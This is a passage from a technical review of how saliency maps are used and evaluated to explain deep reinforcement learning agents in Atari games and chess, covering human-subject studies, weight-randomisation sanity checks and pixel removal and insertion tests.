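| Attention built into the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Two of the five object saliency claims had been tested, the highest share in the table, but both come from one paper, *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* by Annasamy and Sycara (2019). Their visualisations suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent left it uneaten. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the left, and it kept doing so, unsuccessfully, after they inverted the formation of enemy ships. The survey's 46 claims include the comparisons by Mott and colleagues and by van der Wal, both listed as untested, but not Sundar's.

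The percentages need careful interpretation because the survey counts claims, so papers that make more claims carry more weight. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) makes 17 of the 46 claims and tests none of them. Without that paper, the tested share rises from 7 to 10 per cent, which is still low. Two of the 11 papers tested at least one listed claim. The survey also excludes experiments that check a method more generally. For example, Mott and colleagues inserted an extra fish into Seaquest frames and found that the agent attended to it and fired at it, but none of the six claims listed from their paper concerns that experiment.

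### How readings go wrong

Atrey and colleagues describe three recurring problems, one of which is subjectivity. Saliency methods do not define concepts such as aiming, so the viewer supplies them. In the racing game Enduro, Yang and colleagues saw saliency move from the cars to the mileage counter when the agent was near its goal, with 13 cars remaining. They report that "the agent celebrates in advance". Another viewer could say that the agent was checking its progress or had become distracted, and the map would fit each description equally well.

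Some claims are also unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. The survey's example comes from *Graying the Black Box* by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), who report that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues cannot see how to test for misunderstanding. The problem may lie mainly in the wording, though, because a narrower claim would be testable. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver's picture with an enemy's should barely change the Q-values. *Graying the Black Box* also proposes that DQN relies on the displayed score in Breakout. It suggests testing this by training an agent that cannot see the score, but leaves that experiment to others.

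The remaining problem is cognitive bias. People learn games by sorting things into categories and working out what causes what, and Atrey and colleagues argue that researchers expect an agent's network to do the same. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, Yang and colleagues found that two ghosts in the upper right were salient and inferred that Pac-Man therefore "stays in the mid-left section to safely collect dense rewards". A person would play that way for that reason, but the agent might have stayed there because the pellets were there, and the map cannot rule this out. Removing the ghosts and seeing whether Pac-Man still stays would be a more direct test.

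Atrey and colleagues tested three such readings by changing the game, and the results didn't fully support any of them. They chose readings that looked interesting or popular, so the results don't show how often untested readings are wrong.

### What inspection by eye is good for

Comparing maps by eye works best when researchers expect a large difference and predict where it will appear. The hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues met both conditions. Maier and colleagues note that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps, and that they had added the hint themselves. The experiment shows that a viewer can spot strong reliance on an isolated cue, which is much easier than judging whether distant pellets matter slightly more to one agent than to another.

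Inspecting maps can also change researchers' minds about what to test. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame episodes. Before watching them, they thought their Pong agent won by luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But the maps showed little saliency beyond the agent's own paddle while it set up the shot. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. They did not test this, but if they were right, small random changes in the opponent's movement should spoil the shot.

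The researchers were similarly surprised in the other games. In Space Invaders, they could not tell from play alone whether the agent sprayed shots at clusters of enemies or aimed at single targets, and the maps suggested that it aimed at single targets. In Breakout, they expected likely places for a tunnel to be salient from early on. Instead, the chosen place became salient within a single frame and remained salient until the tunnel was finished. These observations are stronger evidence than an explanation invented afterwards, because the researchers had described an expectation that the maps could contradict.

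Maps can also point to a weakness that ordinary play then confirms. In *Visualizing and Discovering Behavioural Weaknesses in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal generated screens on which a Seaquest agent would rate a given action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of the screens showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, although surfacing is the only sensible move when oxygen is that low. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air. When they let it play several games, it died mostly of suffocation, not of collisions with enemies. The death counts are stronger evidence than the pictures, but the researchers might not have looked at causes of death without the pictures.

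### Practice since the survey

Recent papers suggest that habits have changed little. Beylier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers typically draw saliency maps for one trained agent on a few frames, interpret its strategy by eye and rarely test the interpretation. They warn that this encourages researchers to make up stories after the fact. Maier and colleagues report that four surveys of explainable reinforcement learning, including the one by Saulières, repeatedly list objective evaluation as an unmet need.

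Neither paper repeats the count of claims, so the evidence about current practice is weaker than it sounds. Beylier and colleagues cite five works as examples of researchers using maps to interpret strategies, but only one, from 2022, appeared after 2020. They cite Atrey and colleagues' own survey for the statement that researchers rarely test interpretations. Beylier and colleagues know of only two earlier studies that measured saliency systematically to find broader patterns, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* from 2019 and a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues. The 2021 study found that the saliency of PPO agents moved closer to human gaze during training as their performance improved.

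## What people conclude from saliency maps

Several teams have shown saliency maps to other people, rather than interpreting the maps themselves, and asked questions with known answers, such as which way Pac-Man went next. The maps helped people answer some questions but made no measurable difference on others. In one experiment, people did worse with two kinds of map than with no map.

### Matching maps to clips and predicting moves

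Iyer and colleagues tested object saliency on 40 participants at the University of Pittsburgh, who watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. In the matching task, participants watched a five-second clip twice that ended just after an important move, such as a right turn. They then saw three object saliency maps, from before, during and after the decision, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. The maps matched the clip in half of the 20 test trials. In the other half, they came from a clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not tell from Pac-Man's location alone whether the maps matched.

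Participants were right 61.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They improved from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second, so reading these maps may take practice. The researchers also pooled all 40 answers to each trial into one score and report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen matching trial outscores a randomly chosen non-matching one 81 per cent of the time. Pooling averages out individual mistakes, so the group could sort the trials fairly well even though the average participant got only about 12 of 20 right.

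For the prediction task, new clips stopped just before Pac-Man had to choose a direction. After each clip, half of the participants saw three screenshots and the other half saw the three corresponding object maps. Both groups predicted his next move in ten test scenes and circled whatever they thought had influenced it. The map group was right 58.0 per cent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

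Iyer and colleagues conclude that maps and screenshots were equally helpful, but their experiment was too small to show that. If the spreads they report are standard deviations, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 6 points worse with maps than with screenshots to 9 points better. Both groups had also just watched the clip, and no group saw only the clip, so the maps and screenshots may not have helped at all.

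The results varied strongly by scene, and so did which group did better (p = 0.005 for the interaction). The screenshot group did better in one scene and the object-map group in two. In one of those two, Pac-Man continued down towards some pellets instead of turning left towards a cherry. In the screenshot group, 75 per cent expected him to go left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the object-map group, 60 per cent expected him to continue down, and they cited the pellets, which were dark on the map.

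The result for this scene suggests that maps help most when an agent doesn't play as a person would. However, the evidence for any single scene is weak, because the smallest of the three p-values is 0.007 and a cautious threshold for each scene, with ten to compare, would be 0.005. In a follow-up, researchers would need to choose the hard-to-predict scenes before seeing which group did better on them.

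Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, also found that the value of a map depends on the situation. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four objects on each screen, and they recruited 124 people with no training in AI. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. The maps showed how the agent's estimates changed when the researchers altered an object's attributes, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy. The reward bars came from an agent that learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward c, such as damage to an enemy fort:

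$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each bar shows one of these parts, so a viewer can see what the agent expects to gain or lose from an action.

At each of 14 decisions, participants made their prediction before seeing the explanation, so only earlier explanations could help them. No group improved over the session. At three decisions, the group with both maps and reward bars did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both had tried to take everything into account. At another decision, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these people needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

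### Telling agents apart

Greydanus and colleagues asked 31 students to compare two Breakout agents from their hint-pixel experiment. The "overfit" agent had received useful hints and the control agent random ones. The students watched videos of both agents without saliency maps, then the same videos with the maps added. Each time, they said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

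| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Without maps, about two thirds of the students thought the overfit agent mainly used the ball. With maps, about two thirds named the hint pixels. Everyone saw the maps second, so a repeat viewing could explain part of the gain, although students generally said they switched because of "the green dots". Even with maps and an isolated, planted cue, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent.

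Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, set a harder task with no planted cue. They trained three Pac-Man agents with the same network design but different rewards. One received the game's usual points, one only points for power pills, and one the usual points with a penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 online participants named the objects they thought mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs, chose the one they would want to play for them, and received a bonus for picking the higher scorer.

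Two of the four groups saw random clips of play. The other two saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks varied moments when the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best. One group in each pair also saw LRP saliency maps as a green overlay.

| Average result | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
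| Score for naming important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Selecting the clips made more difference than adding maps. No effect of the maps was statistically significant, though the gain from 54 to 65 per cent came close (p = 0.062). Maps appear to have lowered the object score for random clips. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, but a test for a difference in either direction would give p of about 0.07, so the drop could be due to chance. People who saw selected clips with maps also wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies than those who saw the clips alone (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

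### Working out strategies and goals

Anderson and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the agent made decisions. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave descriptions that scored significantly higher than those of the group that saw neither. Overall, participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

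The bars also revealed a flaw that the maps did not. The agent expected penalties for attacking friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy. All eight people who noticed this had seen the bars. Fifteen people mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, and 10 of them had seen saliency maps. The maps may have helped them notice, but about half of all participants had seen maps, so a split of 10 to 5 could easily be chance.

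*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested reward bars together with selected clips. The bars improved people's judgments of what the agents preferred in two games, Pac-Man and Highway.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. They showed 100 participants explanations of single frames and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. With SARFA maps, participants were right 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 53.0 per cent with a video of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9 per cent with a forecast of its rewards and 28.7 per cent with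 a description of its next action.

For every goal, the most common answer with a SARFA map was wrong. For example, people most often thought the goal of the agent trained to lose a life was to eat dots. The question was hard for SARFA, which explains one action at a time, and Towers had helped develop the two methods that did best. Still, participants could not reliably infer a long-term goal from maps of single frames.

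### Saliency as a hint in chess

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people solve chess puzzles themselves. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues' method | Iyer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
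| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

Puri and colleagues describe the maps made with Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map, but their table shows that players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without maps, and took longer. Puri and colleagues report no significance tests.

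SARFA's maps worked as hints for players solving chess puzzles. They highlighted pieces that mattered for the chess engine's move, and a strong engine will usually choose the winning move in a puzzle. The experiment is a poor test of faithfulness, because a faithful map of a weak engine would highlight the reasons for a bad move and probably mislead the player. A map made without using the engine could do very well if it marked the pieces an expert would look at.

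### Confidence and trust

Saliency maps can also make people confident in wrong answers. In the goal experiment by Towers and colleagues, people felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers based on SARFA maps, but only 24 per cent of those answers were right. Across all the explanations, people's ratings of how well they understood them did not track how accurately they answered. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it serves its intended purpose. They recommend measuring what people can do with it, such as predicting an action or a goal.

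People may also trust an agent for the wrong reason. In pilot studies by Huber and colleagues, some people thought an agent was good because its saliency was spread across the screen, which they took to mean it considered more information. The researchers thought the saliency was spread out because the agent had not yet learned what was important. A study's instructions can encourage readings like this. Anderson and colleagues told participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", although an agent has no gaze.

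### What correct answers can establish

Participants can answer correctly even if a map misrepresents the network. In the matching task, three successive object maps show where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, so people could match them to a clip by following the movement and ignoring the shading. Shuffling the shades among the objects could test this. If people still matched the maps equally well, their success would not be evidence about saliency.

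Predicting a move is a better test because the correct answer depends on what the agent did. But a map that brightened the path ahead of Pac-Man would improve predictions without showing why the agent chose that path. Wrong predictions don't prove that a map is unfaithful either, since a faithful map may still confuse people. Some participants in the experiment by Towers and colleagues said the explanations or the task confused them.

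Scoring answers to questions about an agent's strategy requires an answer key. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, two of the researchers decided in advance that all three agents relied on Pac-Man's position. A participant who reported the green area around Pac-Man therefore gained a point whether or not the network depended on it. Maier and colleagues classify studies of human trust as a substitute for validation. The hint-pixel experiment comes closest to having a known answer.

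### Game variants and different architectures

None of these researchers asked people to judge the same agent across variants of a game, or to compare two architectures on the same frames. The agents people compared had the same network design but differed in their rewards or training inputs. Towers and colleagues explained all four of their agents on the same 20 frames, but participants judged one agent at a time and never had to say how two maps of the same frame differed.

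Other studies contain parts of the missing design. *I Don't Think So* (2021) helps people compare two agents through videos of moments when the agents disagree, but it doesn't use saliency maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compares maps of different networks on the same input, but the networks are image classifiers. For each of 20 images, 65 graduate students saw maps from three differently trained models and chose the most comprehensible one. They also rated whether each map was sufficient and made them trust the model, which measures how convincing the map is. *ReShap* (2026) has people predict the actions of Atari agents and rate their trust in them, but it explains the agents with simpler substitute policies instead of saliency maps.

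To study consistency, researchers could show people saliency maps of one Breakout agent before and after the wall of bricks moves, then ask whether the agent will still send the ball through the tunnel. Comparing the answers with the agent's play would measure how often people wrongly expect the same behaviour because the two maps look alike, or different behaviour because the maps look different.

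## Testing whether a map depends on the trained network

People can do well with a saliency map that has little to do with the network, so researchers also test maps without human judges. In the most basic test, they erase what the network has learned by replacing all its weights with random numbers, then check whether the map changes. If a Breakout agent's map stays the same, it can't show what the agent learned. It is also unlikely to reveal the smaller differences between two agents trained from different seeds.

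### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reset the output layer's weights to random values and redraw the map, then do the same for each layer below until no learned weights remain. They call this cascading randomisation. In a second version, they reset only one layer at a time and keep the others intact.

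A gradient map should change when a network's weights are randomized. For example, if a model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. In the real networks, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. For one X-ray, the guided backpropagation maps from a network trained to estimate a child's bone age and from a completely random network were virtually indistinguishable.

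Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such networks can memorise their training images but do no better than guessing on new ones. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten digit changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

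### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, without any training or network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found it strikingly similar to some of them, especially those from guided backpropagation. If the photograph shows a bird, the filter outlines the bird, and a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will find the outline convincing as an explanation.

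They trace the resemblance to convolution, using a network with a single layer. It applies one 3 by 3 filter w at every position, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient of the output f at pixel (i, j) is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, a is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, a is 1 at some positions and 0 at others, which changes the gradient. Edges can therefore show up in the map even if w is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they do not prove it.

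Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that this puts the image's structure into the map regardless of the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in images with a background of zeros. Many Atari screens are mostly black, and black pixels have a value of zero, so their product with any gradient is zero. Even an untrained agent's map would therefore highlight only the objects. Some forms of LRP are equivalent to this multiplication in certain networks, so LRP results are worth repeating with other methods, as Beylier and colleagues did.

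### Measuring how similar two maps are

To decide whether a map has changed, researchers usually use one or more of three measures. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by saliency and compares the ranks. For n pixels without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the maps are unrelated.

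The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows, using each window's mean μ, its variance σ² and the covariance σ_xy between the two maps:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows.

The third measure compares outlines. It divides each map into cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a cell, which gives a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). The score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms.

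These measures can disagree badly. Each of the invented maps below has nine pixels, one for the ball and eight for the background, with the background values listed in the same pixel order.

| Map | Ball | Background | Spearman with A | SSIM with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.01, 0.02, … 0.08 | | |
| B | 1.00 | 0.08, 0.07, … 0.01 | −0.40 | 0.99 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.91, 0.92, … 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

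Maps A and B would look the same to a viewer, with a bright ball on a nearly black background. Their rank correlation is negative because most of the pixels are background, and the faint background values are in opposite orders. Map C is bright all over, but its rank correlation with A is 1 because its pixels are in the same order. On an Atari screen, where most pixels are background, Spearman correlation may mainly reflect faint noise.

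If every value in a saliency map changes sign, its Spearman correlation with the original is −1, although each pixel matters as much as before. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André therefore compare the original map with both the randomised network's map and that map multiplied by −1, and keep the higher similarity. Adebayo and colleagues report Spearman correlation with and without absolute values. For integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the maps stayed similar as the layers became random when absolute values were used, but the correlation fell to zero almost immediately without them. Ignoring signs would hide a real change in an object map where pellets are positive and ghosts negative.

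Both teams also calibrated their measures by comparing randomly generated maps, which should have almost nothing in common. Huber, Limmer and André found average similarities between 0.009 and 0.037. This confirms that pure noise doesn't produce high scores, but two maps of the same game frame can share the outlines of its objects even if the networks are unrelated. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, deals with this by also comparing the trained and randomised maps with the input itself. If both closely resemble the input, that may explain why they resemble each other.

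### What the objections leave of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorts the results of such tests. For example, a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit for that reason, and the correct map of a trained network also highlights it, so the two maps can agree even if the saliency method works perfectly.

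Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something visible. In one, an image could contain both a digit and a shape, and one network learned to identify the digit and another the shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for random networks. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, so their results show that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights, but not how strongly.

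Breakout may have the same problem as the digits, because its screen shows little besides the ball, paddle, bricks and score. A better test would use an agent that has learned to ignore a visible object, such as a second ball in Pong that earns no reward.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to how researchers randomise the network and compare the resulting maps. Randomising from the output layer down initially leaves the learned features of the lower layers in place, so even a faithful map may change little at first. The similarity measures also favour noisy methods, because a noisy map has little similarity to any other map and therefore seems sensitive to the weights. They take both points from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022). They add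 that scaling each map by its smallest and largest values makes the comparison depend on a few extreme pixels.

One of their remedies is to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. This made gradient maps look considerably less sensitive to the weights, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore seems to account for only a small part of the differences between methods. Their other remedy avoids similarity measures and asks how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random:

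$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the original map, ê is the map of the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. No method came out best on every task. Some researchers have dropped SSIM, the most disputed measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, still uses cascading randomisation but reports Spearman and HOG scores instead.

The test's results also depend on the network's architecture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs, and concluded that the results depended more on the network than on the method. Guided backpropagation was sensitive to the weights of one detector, EfficientDet-D0, because that network lacks the units at which the method discards negative gradients, so the method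 behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM even though the pattern had shifted. Comparisons of agents with different architectures should therefore include the test for each agent, since a saliency method may be much less sensitive to the weights of one than to those of another.

These critics still require a map to depend on the network it explains. Yona and Greenfeld worry that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient. A program that used the weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would meet this requirement. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a test for the opposite error, where a map changes even though the network's behaviour does not. The test shifts the input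 and adjusts the network so that its behaviour stays the same, then checks whether the map stays the same too. The random pattern would fail because any adjustment to the weights changes it.

### The test on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André trained one DQN agent on each of four games: Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five perturbation methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a square of one colour across the frame and records how the Q-value of the chosen action changes.
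- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, applied to the Q-values of all actions.
- SARFA also covers or blurs one patch at a time, but scores only what is specific to the chosen action.
- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and gives each pixel the average Q-value of the frames in which it stayed visible.
- LIME divides the frame into regions of similar pixels, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from the visible regions.

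Cascading randomisation on 1,000 states per game showed that most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested. LIME passed on Spearman correlation and SSIM, but its HOG similarity was very high, probably because LIME uses the same regions for every version of the network. The outlines of those regions stay the same even when the scores inside them change.

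Noise Sensitivity was the other exception, because its maps changed little when only the output layer was randomized. To find out why, Huber, Limmer and André modified the method in two ways. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, made the maps depend far more on the weights.

Some algebra suggests why. Suppose that blurring a patch changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and that W holds the weights of the output layer. The Q-values then change by WΔh, and Noise Sensitivity gives the patch a score of

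$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\,\Delta h\rVert^2$$

If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance v, the expected score for n actions is ½nv‖Δh‖². So even with a random output layer, the patches that change the hidden layer most get the highest scores on average. Two agents that detect the same objects but value actions differently could therefore have similar Noise Sensitivity maps. By contrast, a score for one action depends on whether that action's weights point in the same direction as Δh.

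The finding is limited because the benchmark used DQN agents, while Greydanus and colleagues developed the method for actor-critic agents. Training with useful hints can also change every layer of a network, and the maps did depend on the lower layers, so the finding doesn't undermine their hint-pixel experiment.

### Uncovering the screen

Huber, Limmer and André also ran an insertion test, because randomisation can't show whether a map marks the right pixels. The test starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen, most salient first. After each step, the agent receives the partly uncovered frame. If the map is right, the agent's output for the chosen action should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered.

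The test had four versions. Each covered the frame with either black or random noise and measured either the Q-value, for the agent's view of the state, or the advantage, for its choice of action. The table shows the method with the highest average in each version, with the score of a randomly generated map in brackets.

| Game | State value, black | Action choice, black | State value, noise | Action choice, noise |
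|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Noise Sensitivity 0.38 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |

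The ranking of methods holds only partly across games. SARFA was best for action choice on black in three games and second in Breakout. Occlusion Sensitivity came second on that test in Pac-Man but last in Breakout, where it scored below a random map. If LIME's three ways of dividing the frame are counted as separate methods, making seven in total, the Pac-Man ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the Frostbite ranking, 0.64 with Space Invaders and 0.14 with Breakout. For state value on black, the correlations are 0.89, 0.64 and 0.57. Each game had only one agent, so these differences could come from the particular agents as well as the games.

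Changing the cover had a larger effect than changing the game. For state value in Pac-Man, the rankings with black and noise covers correlate at −0.79, so methods that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. Huber, Limmer and André suspected that the scores depended on how each method covers the screen when it makes its map, so they reran Occlusion Sensitivity with grey squares instead of black ones. Its score for state value in Pac-Man with the noise cover rose from 0.54 to 2.98, higher than any method in the table, but its results with the black cover fell to about the level of random maps. The same happened to SARFA when they switched it from black patches to blurring.

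Their choice of settings may have contributed. They tried 4,918 combinations and selected those with good insertion scores on ten states, within a limit of three seconds per map. This gave every method a fair chance to do well on the test, but the final scores are therefore for methods tuned to that kind of test.

### Removing pixels, and the problem of circular grading

Sundar used the reverse procedure to compare object saliency with pixel maps. It removes the most salient parts of the frame first and measures how far the agent's output falls. At each step, the program replaces all pixels in a 9 by 9 area around the next most salient pixel. The score is called AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve:

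$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]\right\rangle$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the frame after k removals, f is the softmax output for the action chosen on the original frame, and the angle brackets mean an average over frames. In an invented example, f falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and then 0.25, so the score is (0 + 0.20 + 0.25)/3 = 0.15. If the map ranked an irrelevant patch first, the values of f might be 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30, and the score would be about 0.07.

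Sundar averaged the scores over one episode of Ms. Pac-Man played by one DQN agent. Object saliency scored highest and Grad-CAM lowest. The optimised mask did about as well as object saliency in the first few steps, but object saliency's advantage grew as the program removed more of the frame. Guided backpropagation scored slightly higher than plain gradients. Both fell below zero in the middle of the test, which means the removals made the chosen action more attractive to the agent.

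The result is less impressive than it looks because the test resembles object saliency, the method that scored best on it. Both hide part of the frame and measure the effect on the chosen action, and AOPC computes its softmax share from the same Q-values that object saliency uses. The optimised mask, the closest competitor, also relies on searching for regions whose removal lowers the output.

The test is only partly circular, because object saliency hides one object at a time while AOPC removes areas cumulatively. The high score suggests that the effects of hiding single objects are a reasonable guide to the effect of hiding many. It does not show that either kind of hiding predicts how the agent would react to a real change in the game. Huber, Limmer and André avoided removal tests because they considered such tests too similar to perturbation methods, but their results for black and grey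 squares show that insertion has a similar problem.

Sundar says that the program removes the most important pixels first, but under her formula the highest scores belong to objects that count against the chosen action. Removing those first should raise f and give a negative AOPC, so she presumably ranked the objects differently for this test.

Removal tests have nevertheless become common for agents. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers often remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and check how far the agent's performance drops. Some also remove the unimportant features, which should make little difference. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that in medical imaging, the results depend on the size of the removed patches, what replaces them and which output the test measures. When researchers removed the most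 salient parts of images and retrained the network, several saliency methods did little better than random rankings.

### Gradient maps of agents

In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) dispute the edge detector result for agents. They applied six gradient methods to several types of agent playing Breakout and Seaquest, and found guided backpropagation the most useful. In one Seaquest frame, guided backpropagation marked a fish at the agent's usual depth much more strongly than two fish elsewhere. The agent had learned to stay at that depth and shoot left or right. An edge detector would have outlined all three fish similarly.

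The maps also helped Rosynski and colleagues find programming errors that a high score alone would not have revealed. One agent scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, but its maps for the part of the network that estimates state value were strong and chaotic. The researchers traced this to two mistakes in how they had connected that part.

These examples suggest that guided backpropagation reflects something about the network, but Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not randomise any weights. Some of their observations were about the strength of the gradients, including how it varied over a whole video. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the same range, which removes differences in overall strength. Training could therefore change the strength of a method's gradients while leaving the pattern of its map much the same.

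The three studies rank the same methods very differently.

| Method | Randomisation, image classifiers | Removal test, Sundar | Inspection by eye, Rosynski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | Slightly below guided backpropagation | Very noisy |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Below object saliency and optimised masks | Best and most stable |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Lowest | Stable, but no visible link to the chosen action |

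Grad-CAM is the clearest example of a method that depends on the network's weights but may still explain an agent's choices poorly. Rosynski and colleagues expected it to highlight a fish that the agent was avoiding or aiming at, but it did not. They suspect that averaging over many features hides the few that determine the action.

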